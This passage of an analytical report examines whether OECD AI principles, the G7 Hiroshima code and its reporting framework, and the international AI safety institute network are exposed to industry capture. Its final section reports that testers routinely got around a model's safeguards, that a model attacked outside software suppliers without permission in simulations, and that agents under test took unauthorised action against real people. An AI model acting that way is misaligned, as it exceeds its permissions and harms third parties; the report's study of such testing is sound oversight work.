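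Due diligence here means the OECD's standard six-step procedure for finding and dealing with harm. Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applications. The bank first writes responsible conduct into its policies. It then looks for possible harms and finds that the software rejects too many people from certain neighbourhoods. It corrects the fault or stops using the software, checks whether the correction worked, reports publicly on what it did, and helps compensate the applicants it wrongly turned down.

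OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that monitors the OECD's standards for multinational companies, responded to the guidance in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its members and their union partners had pressed for a strong text for two years, and they were disappointed with the result. They wanted the guidance to list, with examples, the harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment, and to warn about repressive governments that misuse AI, but it does neither. They welcomed its emphasis on consulting the people whom AI affects, and they think it covers points that many other standards and laws miss.

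Campaigners had two years of access but did not get the text they wanted. It is unclear from this who kept the list of harms out. Companies had a motive, since critics could have used a published list to judge them, but some governments may also have objected, or officials may have thought that a list would soon be out of date.

The guidance may still have some practical force. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinationals run national contact points, offices that hear complaints about companies. OECD Watch advises campaigners to cite the AI guidance in such complaints. The Australian contact point (AusNCP) reported in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that the OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies compare the guidance with national rules. The OECD runs a separate reporting framework for AI developers on behalf of the G7.

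### What outsiders can read, and whom they can question

Anyone can read the principles, their history, the names of the 2018–19 experts and the evaluation of the committee. The expert network also publishes some meeting summaries. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) lists the participants, but the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but bars them from revealing who said it. The summary therefore shows that IBM attended, but not what it asked for.

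Other papers are less open. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) include rules for the network's members on the confidentiality of discussions and materials. Committee papers often become public only after the committee or the Council declassifies them. The 2024 report on the principles is marked "For Official Use", although the Austrian chancellery has put a copy on its website. The OECD's *Consultation Meeting with Representatives of the Trade Union Advisory Committee* (2017), which records a 2016 meeting between OECD ambassadors' representatives and the unions, has the same mark.

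Review of the principles is mostly internal. The Digital Policy Committee, which proposed them, also reports to the Council on whether they work. Its next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones can be up to ten years apart, a long time in this field. The Council also commissions outside scrutiny of the organisation as a whole, and in October 2023 it declassified an independent evaluator's report, which the OECD (2023) then released. But a citizen who thinks the AI principles are too weak cannot complain to a court or ombudsman, and national contact points hear complaints only about companies.

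### Monitoring AI policies and incidents

Two of the OECD's databases give outsiders information about AI, and one of them covers government policies. Twice a year the OECD asks national contact persons to report new laws, strategies and programmes, and in January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It is useful for comparing countries, but governments supply the entries and have little reason to advertise policies that failed. It also records only what governments have announced, not whether companies changed their behaviour.

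The AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD opened in November 2023, is more directly relevant to capture. It uses software to search news reports for cases in which AI caused harm or could have done so, and groups the articles about each case, so companies do not control what goes in. If a newspaper reports that a hospital's diagnostic software missed tumours, the case can appear whether or not the manufacturer admits the fault.

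Its weakness is that it records only incidents that journalists hear about. Faults that engineers find and fix inside a company usually stay out of the news, as does harm that victims never trace to AI, such as an unfair rejection by a hiring program. A rise in recorded incidents may also reflect more press interest rather than more harm. The OECD has no power to inspect AI developers the way ship inspectors could board and inspect vessels after the *Torrey Canyon*.

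### Wide influence and loose wording

Defenders of the OECD can point to how widely others have used its work. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI use the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. An American standards agency drew on its system for classifying AI, and Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national AI strategies build on the principles.

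Most of the firm evidence of copying into law concerns the OECD's definition of an AI system. The definition matters because it determines which products a law covers. It is also worth lobbying over, since a company that got one word changed at the OECD might escape obligations in many countries. The influence of the principles themselves is harder to measure. The evidence comes from governments reporting to the OECD, which wrote the principles, and a government strategy that promises fairness and investment in research might have promised both anyway.

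In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that high-level principles like the G20's, which come from the OECD's, are vague enough to suit opposing policies. Their example is fairness in AI, which every G20 member supports. They write that applying it to facial recognition means banning the technology in the EU, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

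Companies have similar freedom. The 2024 text calls for mechanisms to override or shut down dangerous systems "as appropriate" and for developers to explain their systems' decisions "where feasible and useful". A company can endorse both provisions without changing anything, because it can judge for itself what is appropriate or feasible. Governments that reported difficulties in the December 2023 questionnaire said the main one was turning such broad values into practical measures.

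Capture is one possible explanation for the loose wording. Another is that dozens of governments with different laws had to agree on every sentence and wanted the text to last through rapid changes in technology. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would need to show that companies deliberately weakened a stricter text. USCIB's satisfaction shows only that its members liked the result.

The second objection concerns membership. The OECD's *Participation Plan* (2023) lets countries such as Brazil, Egypt and South Africa take part in the committee's meetings, but only members decide. China and India can attend when the committee invites them. China has had an offer of a regular place since 2006 and India since 2013, but neither had accepted by 2023. Their absence is therefore partly their own choice, though a government may reasonably see little point in attending negotiations in which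 it has no say.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend smaller groups in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They expect like-minded countries to cooperate most deeply because a wider membership has less in common. They also prefer many overlapping forums to a single world body, since some can fail while others succeed. Their co-author Andrew Wyckoff directed the OECD's science and technology work when the OECD wrote its AI principles. Their argument that smaller groups act faster is sensible, but like-minded members can share a blind spot. They also want governments to work closely and continuously with industry because few others understand advanced AI. Berman calls this dependence on industry's knowledge "information capture".

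### The OECD's exposure on each condition

The OECD's exposure on access was low when it prepared the 2019 principles, because unions and campaign groups joined the expert group before there was a draft and had the same formal standing as companies. Exposure has been medium since the 2024 revision. Unions and campaign groups still have a regular place, but officials did more of the preparation, and company staff have held leading positions in the expert network. Countries outside the OECD have had no vote at any stage. This does not change the rating, because the checklist covers groups within society, but it limits whose public interest the members consider.

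The OECD gets a medium rating for oversight. It publishes far more than the Basel Committee did during the Basel II negotiations, including the names of its experts and evaluations of its work. But outsiders still can't tell who argued for what, and the OECD's committee largely reviews its own standard.

Few members of the public follow the OECD's AI work, so its exposure to capture through low salience is high. In mid-2023, after rapid growth, the OECD's AI website had just over 50,000 users a month from 100 countries. That is a good audience for a policy database, but it probably consists mostly of officials, researchers and lobbyists. A voter who worries about AI is unlikely to know that the OECD wrote the definition in the law. Campaigners such as OECD Watch do follow particular texts closely, which brings the rating close to medium.

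The OECD's access to outside information rates medium. Its incident monitor draws on press reports, which can contradict a company's account of a product already in use. But the OECD has to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose about what happens inside their laboratories, such as how they tested a new model before release.

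## The G7 and its code of conduct for AI developers, 2023–2026

The G7's code of conduct addresses the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, a much smaller group than the OECD's principles address. Most of the leading developers outside China are based in G7 countries, so these governments can put real pressure on them, and the developers have good reason to care what they ask for. The G7 wrote the code in about five months, and much of it repeats promises that several of the companies had already made to the White House.

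### Five months from mandate to code

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on systems that generate text and images. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted their instruction to work "in an inclusive manner". A working group of G7 officials took up the task, and that summer the OECD's staff used its input to draft a report on the risks and opportunities of these systems. Digital ministers met online on 7 September. According to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they invited two international organisations: the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that cooperate on AI projects.

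In its statement after that meeting, the G7 (2023) listed ten possible principles for developers. The ministers said they still planned to consult academics, civil society and industry. By mid-October they had added an eleventh, on protecting personal data and intellectual property.

The European Commission then surveyed the public on the draft from 13 to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*. Ministers had already approved the draft for consultation, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* describes the survey as a way to define the EU's position within the G7. The leaders adopted the principles and the code on 30 October, ten days after the survey closed. The list had eleven items both before and after the survey, though the replies may have affected the details.

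In the statement that adopted the code, the G7 (2023) leaders also told ministers to consult more widely, including in developing countries. This wider consultation came too late to influence the first version of the code, but it could influence later work, such as the principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, which ministers endorsed in December. In their December statement, the G7 (2023) ministers thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part in consultations but named none of them. The three statements therefore don't show which companies the governments consulted or what those companies asked for. The OECD, by contrast, named the experts who worked on its principles.

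### What the companies had already promised

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Days later, Blinken and Raimondo, the American secretaries of state and commerce, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they would work through the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". The US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) reported that the United States had done so.

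Comparing the headline commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) with those in the G7 code supports that account.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external tests for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers | Measures to identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage |
| Flaws found after release | Rewards for outsiders who report them | Find and fix them, and where appropriate deal with misuse |
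| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | The same |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Also with civil society and academia |
| Security | Against hackers and insiders | Adds physical security |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or similar labels | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| Research | Societal risks, bias and privacy | Societal, safety and security risks |
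| Use of AI for public benefit | Climate change, cancer and others | Climate change, health, education and others |
| Company policies on AI risk | No separate commitment | Write them, apply them and publish them |
| Technical standards | No separate commitment | Help develop them and, where appropriate, adopt them |
| Data | No separate commitment | Protect personal data and intellectual property |

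Eight of the code's eleven actions have a counterpart in the White House list, sometimes in almost the same words. The G7 also widened the scope. The White House commitments on particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, but the code has no such threshold.

The code became stricter in some ways and weaker in others between September and October. The September draft called on companies to "endeavor" to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the final version dropped "endeavor". But the final version also added "where technically feasible" to the item on watermarks and removed environmental risks from the item on research. A company or a government might have lobbied for either of the last two changes, and the published statements don't show who proposed them.

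At least one company, the start-up Inflection AI, was content with the result. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* reproduced all eleven actions and stated the company's support for every one. Inflection thought it crucial that the code built on the White House commitments, which it had signed in July.

The companies had agreed to most of the code's content before the public saw a draft, which resembles the early-start advantage Lall found in the Basel talks but isn't good evidence of capture. The American government announced its plan openly, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Drezner's theory that powerful states write the rules explains these events at least as well as capture does. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would also have to show that the public needed something stricter in 2023 and that the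 companies worked to prevent it.

### Who wrote the reporting questions

A voluntary code has little effect if nobody can tell who follows it. In December 2023 the ministers promised to develop monitoring tools, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to build them. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that G7 officials oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, with advice from businesses, academics, civil society groups and research institutes. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested the draft between July and September 2024. They included AI developers and research institutions, but also firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services and might gain customers from a new reporting scheme.

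Outside groups thus had a larger role in the questionnaire than in the code. They could influence how companies would describe their conduct, but G7 leaders had already decided what conduct to ask for.

The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Organisations answer in writing, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

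Nobody verifies the information that organisations submit to the OECD under the G7 code of conduct. The OECD states on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions, and that taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. If a company writes that independent experts test its models before release, the OECD does not ask for the test results or contact the experts.

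### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's website listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. The organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much of advanced AI development the framework covers.

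The most notable Western developers missing from the list are Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI. No Chinese developer appears on it either. Under the first version's rules, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had signed up to the OECD's AI principles, and China met none of these conditions.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application* names 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part, and all 13 published a report in 2025, although Amazon's came six months after the first deadline. The second round has gone less well so far. The OECD (2026) announced in May that more than 50 organisations, including Mistral, had pledged to report under a new version of the questionnaire. It encouraged them to report by 1 September, but only about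 20 had done so by the end of November. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 haven't published another report, though some may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

### What the reports reveal

The most thorough study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and conducted interviews.

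They found most answers too general to check. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often didn't distinguish current practices from plans. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices and ten mixed these with details about particular models, so the answers are hard to compare. Some of the leading developers, which had the most capacity to answer fully, relied heavily on links to their own documents. A company can change a linked page later, so readers may be unable to tell what it originally reported.

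The questions were partly at fault, because many covered whether an organisation did something but not how. A developer could truthfully report that it had a procedure for serious incidents without saying who could halt a release or whether anyone had ever halted one.

Bogen and colleagues are broadly favourable to the framework. They think filling in the questionnaire can help companies find gaps in their own procedures, and that business customers can use the reports to choose a supplier. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Bogen and colleagues disclose both facts and say donations did not influence their findings. These ties are a reason to treat the study's praise more cautiously than its criticism.

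The study also reports two facts that bear on capture. Seventeen organisations joined the task force that advised on the questionnaire, but fewer than half of them submitted a report, so some had a say in questions they didn't answer. And when researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that did report, they heard objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Companies may reasonably fear a crude score, but without any way to compare them, a company that submits a weak report faces few consequences.

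Version 2.0, released in May 2026, fixes some of these problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?* that it replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has different questions for companies that develop models and companies that use them. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But Saeri and colleagues still call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". It has no questions about which risks a company faces or which precautions address each risk.

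That omission matters because companies left to choose their own topics tend to avoid some of the most serious ones. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed and so were not in the sample, which means the figures may not describe the companies at the frontier.

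### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 has no permanent secretariat. A different member takes the presidency each year, hosts the summit and largely sets the agenda. Japan launched the Hiroshima process, Italy had the reporting framework built, and Canada then shifted the group's attention to AI adoption.

At Kananaskis in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity" and a roadmap to help businesses adopt AI. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, the roadmap used the Hiroshima process mainly to build trust in AI. Ministers meeting in Montréal that December noted the "interest" in continued use of the reporting framework and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, but did not ask anyone to verify them.

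France held the next summit at Evian in June 2026. *G7 France*, a book of essays published for the occasion, forecast a focus on AI safety and stronger international governance. The leaders held a working session with the heads of AI companies. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the participants. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) describes it as only the second time that G7 leaders had met private companies in a formal summit session. The first was with internet executives in 2011.

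The leaders then asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme could make governments more dependent on the companies they are supposed to monitor. A minister hoping for early access to a developer's best model may hesitate to criticise its safety report.

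The annual change of G7 presidency has disrupted the Hiroshima process less than one might expect. The three countries that held the presidency after Japan all continued the process, and participation grew. The host seems to affect who takes part, since no French organisation reported in 2025 and ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency. But the process has continued largely because of the OECD, which runs the reporting framework, and Japan, which started a Friends Group of supporting countries and keeps an archive of the documents.

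Oversight suffers more, because the working group of officials has no chief executive whom a parliament could question, and no office receives complaints that a company has broken the code. By the time anyone finds out whether a promise has been kept, another government is usually in charge. Outsiders do some of the tracking. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes the summit documents and counts the commitments in them. It found that digital subjects made up 47% of the commitments in the leaders' declarations at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Evian, where the leaders made an unusually large number of commitments on other matters.

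### Business, unions and civil society

The G7 recognises several "engagement groups" that represent parts of society. The Business 7 consists of national business federations, the Labour 7 of trade unions and the Civil 7 of campaign groups and charities. They have much the same formal standing. Each writes recommendations before the summit and presents them to the host government, which decides how much time to give each group. None has a vote or a permanent seat in the working group.

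Technology companies have other ways to reach the G7. Tech7, which represents the technology industry, sent recommendations to the digital ministers in April 2023, before the Hiroshima process began, and offered its members' expertise on rules for moving data between countries. In May 2026 it organised the event at which the OECD launched Version 2.0. Kirton distinguishes the Evian session, where the heads of the AI companies joined the leaders' own discussion, from the usual meeting with the Business 7, where business representatives present their views.

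Membership of the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that help promote the Hiroshima process, is similarly uneven. Of the 32 members (out of 38) that CAIDP names, 20 are companies, one is a software trade association and none is a trade union. CAIDP joined in 2025 as one of the first civil society members. That year it also urged the G7 leaders to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law. It was still a member in 2026, so critics can take part, but the G7 governments have not made the principles legally enforceable.

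Some of the imbalance is hard to avoid, because members of the Partners' Community are supposed to encourage AI developers to submit reports, and other companies are well placed to do that. The imbalance is harder to justify at a summit session on the future of AI, which concerns people whose jobs may change at least as much as it concerns the people who sell the models.

### The case for a small club

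Supporters of the G7 process point first to its speed. The ministers wrote in December 2023 that it "shows that democracies can act quickly". The G7 went from a mandate to a code in five months, while the OECD took a year to go from deciding to form an expert group to finishing its principles. The G7 was faster partly because its officials built on the OECD's principles and the White House commitments. The short schedule also left almost no time for public comment.

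A better argument is that the governments that agreed on the code also had the power to regulate most of the companies it addresses. Most of these companies are American, and others are based in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The governments disagreed about how to regulate them, because the European Union was completing a binding law and the United States preferred voluntary promises. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) lets each jurisdiction implement the code in its own way, so both could accept it. A larger forum might have taken years to reach agreement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, regard the code as pivotal to global AI governance and see the process as a route to a common framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

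The objection is that a few rich countries wrote a code for technology that people use everywhere. The Friends Group had 66 countries and regions by March 2026, but Japan launched it only in May 2024, so most members were endorsing a text that others had finished. Companies from thirteen members could not report under the first version, according to Bogen and colleagues, who name Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates among the places excluded. A government that hosts a leading developer may have more power to regulate it, but it also has a commercial interest in the company's success, which may make it less demanding.

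Starting with a small group was reasonable in 2023, when chatbots were spreading quickly and no international code existed for the companies that made them. Three years later, urgency is a much weaker excuse for the lack of verification.

### The G7's exposure at two stages

The G7's exposure to capture changed between the drafting of the code in 2023 and the monitoring that began in 2025.

| Condition | Drafting, 2023 | Monitoring, 2025–2026 |
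|---|---|---|
| Access | High | Medium |
| Oversight | High | Medium |
| Salience | Medium | High |
| Outside information | Medium | High |

Access was high-risk at the drafting stage because governments wrote the draft, and a one-week survey on an approved draft is too little to change that rating. The rating improved to medium once academics and civil society groups helped prepare the questionnaire, though companies still far outnumber them in the Partners' Community.

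For oversight, the G7's exposure in 2023 is rated high for the same reason as the Basel Committee's. The G7 published a draft, but it negotiated in private and nobody outside could demand an explanation. Anyone can now read the companies' reports in full, which lowers exposure to medium. It stays above low because no outside body can review the reports or require a company to correct them.

In 2023 the general press covered the summit and its plans for AI. The Evian session also made news, and Euronews (2026) called AI a major topic of the summit, but the reporting framework remains a specialist subject. Most respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey were researchers or others who work on AI, yet about half had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail.

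The rating for outside information also got worse, because monitoring the code requires different evidence from drafting it. Officials needed to know what AI systems could do when they drafted the code, and independent researchers could test the chatbots already on sale. Whoever monitors it has to know how a company guards its unreleased models and what it does when a safety test goes badly, but the reporting framework provides only the company's own account of that.

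## The network of AI safety institutes, 2023–2026

AI safety institutes are government bodies that can test models themselves, so they depend less on companies' own accounts than the G7's reporting framework does. Since November 2024, the institutes of nine countries and the European Union have belonged to an international network that publishes advice on how to test advanced AI. The network issues no rules, but rule-makers may come to rely on its methods.

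### From the AI summits to San Francisco

The network grew out of international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first in November 2023, when the British and American governments announced institutes that would evaluate the most advanced models, as TIME reported. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network there.

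American officials also announced the network's members. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were possible members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. But in September Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

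The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Government experts met leading AI developers, academics and civil society leaders there, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Of this, $1 million came from the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropies jointly support, and most of the rest came from governments.

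Both founding institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would now coordinate the network.

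*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the British renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's work and gave the public fewer chances to contest it. The first claim goes too far. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies on whether chatbots misinform voters, on AI-generated images of child abuse and on how AI changes people's productivity at work. The list does not settle whether campaigners have any say over such studies. Nothing in the official announcements suggests that companies asked for the new names, which fit the two governments' growing emphasis on national security and innovation.

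### Joint tests and shared advice

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and tendency to invent things when answering from a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results. A later exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

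*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the network's coordination as increasingly nominal because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. But the American and British institutes kept working together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment involved two members, so it does not show that the full network still tests models together.

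The network has turned towards written advice. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, which appear in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider whether a model's safeguards work differently in other languages. Few people would object to these points, but the members left five harder questions open, including how much evaluators should disclose and what they should test first when money is short.

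The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is a guide to automatically marked tests for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI systems they did not build. It recommends that evaluators keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score, record whether the model's safeguards were switched on, and compare a sample of the automatic marks with human ones. The guide draws heavily on a NIST draft. It does not cover AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Agents are the next priority, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

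### How a testing method can become a rule

A sceptic could object that a technical forum with no binding powers has nothing to capture. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the early institutes cannot delay a model's release or punish its developer. The network has no more power than its members, so a company that dislikes the July guide can ignore it.

Laws often require a test without specifying how to run it, which weakens this objection. Suppose a law demands extra precautions for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt. If the evaluator allows one attempt, the model will solve about 30% of the tasks, and the law won't require the precautions. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about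 83%, and the law will require them, even though neither the law nor the model has changed.

AI testers choose how many attempts a model gets at each task and how much computing power it may use. The UK institute found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears. In the July guide, the network's members left open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A developer that wants a low score has an interest in the answer, as does a small testing firm that can't afford the expensive version, though the firm's reasons may be legitimate.

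Such advice could acquire legal weight in several steps. Developers of general-purpose AI can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As the network's members note in the guide, the code requires evidence that a test's results are sound, hold outside the laboratory and can be reproduced by others. A developer could cite the guide to show that its tests meet this requirement, and European officials could accept that. Other governments might then copy the practice because companies already follow it. Firms can see this possibility even if no government has taken these steps. At the San Francisco meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported mandatory testing of advanced models but added that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it."

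The sceptic is still partly right that companies have little reason to influence what the network has published so far. The July guide mostly advises evaluators to record and justify their choices. It sets no pass mark and leaves the interpretation of results to others, so a company would gain little by weakening it. Advice on testing agents could matter more, because agents can act on other people's computers and a future regulator might want to know which ones are safe to release.

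### Who took part in San Diego and Seoul

The members reached their preliminary consensus around the San Diego meeting of December 2025. Official accounts describe the guests only in general terms, without naming any company or outside researcher. The British government mentioned academia and industry, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) refers to "industry and other technical organizations". None of the accounts mentions a campaign group or trade union.

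According to the February note, the open questions came out of discussions between the members and the AI industry. The note also records that "attendees" did not reach consensus on whether evaluators should use a fixed template for their reports. If that word includes the industry guests, companies may have had some influence over which points counted as agreed. It would be useful to know who objected to a fixed template, because reports in a common format are easier to compare, and some companies in the G7's framework had resisted comparisons.

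Civil society organisations did attend the next meeting of this kind, in Seoul in July 2026, alongside industry leaders. But the network finished its guide at the same time, so anyone who first joined the discussion in Seoul was too late to shape the guide, though they could still influence the planned work on agents.

Neither the February note nor the July guide mentions a public consultation on its text. NIST, an American agency, did put the draft behind the guide out for public comment early in 2026, months before the network finished its own version. A university or a union with enough technical knowledge could therefore have influenced the guide indirectly by commenting on the NIST draft, perhaps without knowing that ten members would build on it.

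The network could name its outside contributors, as a related project has done. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also came out of the summits and reviews the scientific evidence, lists 19 civil society reviewers and 14 from industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Several staff of the UK institute served in the report's secretariat. The list has gaps, such as the absence of any trade union, but publishing it lets readers see them.

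### What parliaments and auditors can ask

The network has published its conclusions but no minutes from San Diego or Seoul, and the July guide lists no authors. Government representatives are sometimes easier to identify than the guests. For example, the Australian Department of Industry published a photograph of an earlier meeting in Vancouver with the names of nine government representatives.

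Each institute answers to its own government. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so members of Parliament can question the responsible minister and the National Audit Office can examine the department's spending. Parliamentary scrutiny has already raised doubts about the institute's mandate and independence, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The European Parliament can question the Commission, which represents the EU in the network.

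Congress has similar powers over the US Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the American institute a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, a commerce secretary can reshape the institute fairly freely.

By November, the institute's position had become less clear. It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting leaves fewer records for Congress to request, though a president may have good reasons to want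 quick advice on a dangerous technology. Without published research, outsiders can't compare the institute's findings with the government's decisions.

A national parliament can examine only its own country's part in the network. If a Kenyan legislator wanted to know why the July guide leaves out tests of safeguards, Kenya's representative could explain Kenya's position, but nobody could make the British coordinator or the American delegation explain theirs to the Kenyan parliament. No court, ombudsman or auditor has authority over the network as a whole.

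### An American institute with American aims

The United States has been open about what it wants from the network. In its statement on the February note, NIST wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement there. It added that the institute takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

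The statement is franker than most, but every government pursues its interests abroad. It fits Drezner's view that powerful states write the rules. NIST also noted that the preliminary consensus reflected much of the American institute's own work, and the July guide draws on the institute's draft throughout. Expertise may explain much of this, since the American institute had a detailed text ready and other members would have had little reason to write one from scratch.

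The harder question for a theory of capture is how the American government decided what its interests were. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, who succeeded Raimondo as commerce secretary, directed the institute to help industry develop voluntary standards. The department has also made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An office with those duties will probably hear from developers more often than from anyone else. Kahler and Lake would expect firms in this situation to favour an informal network, which leaves decisions with officials the firms already know.

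This does not show that developers wrote the American position. The administration wants American companies to lead in AI, but it also wants to know whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and these aims can conflict. Several other members of the network host few or no leading developers, so they have less commercial reason to be lenient with developers. Their influence depends on having enough experts to challenge an American draft, which a small institute may lack.

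### Tests that companies don't control

The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government (2025). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems.

The UK institute also publishes results that companies might prefer to keep private. In 2024 it and its American counterpart found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on an Anthropic model. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own, in which AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

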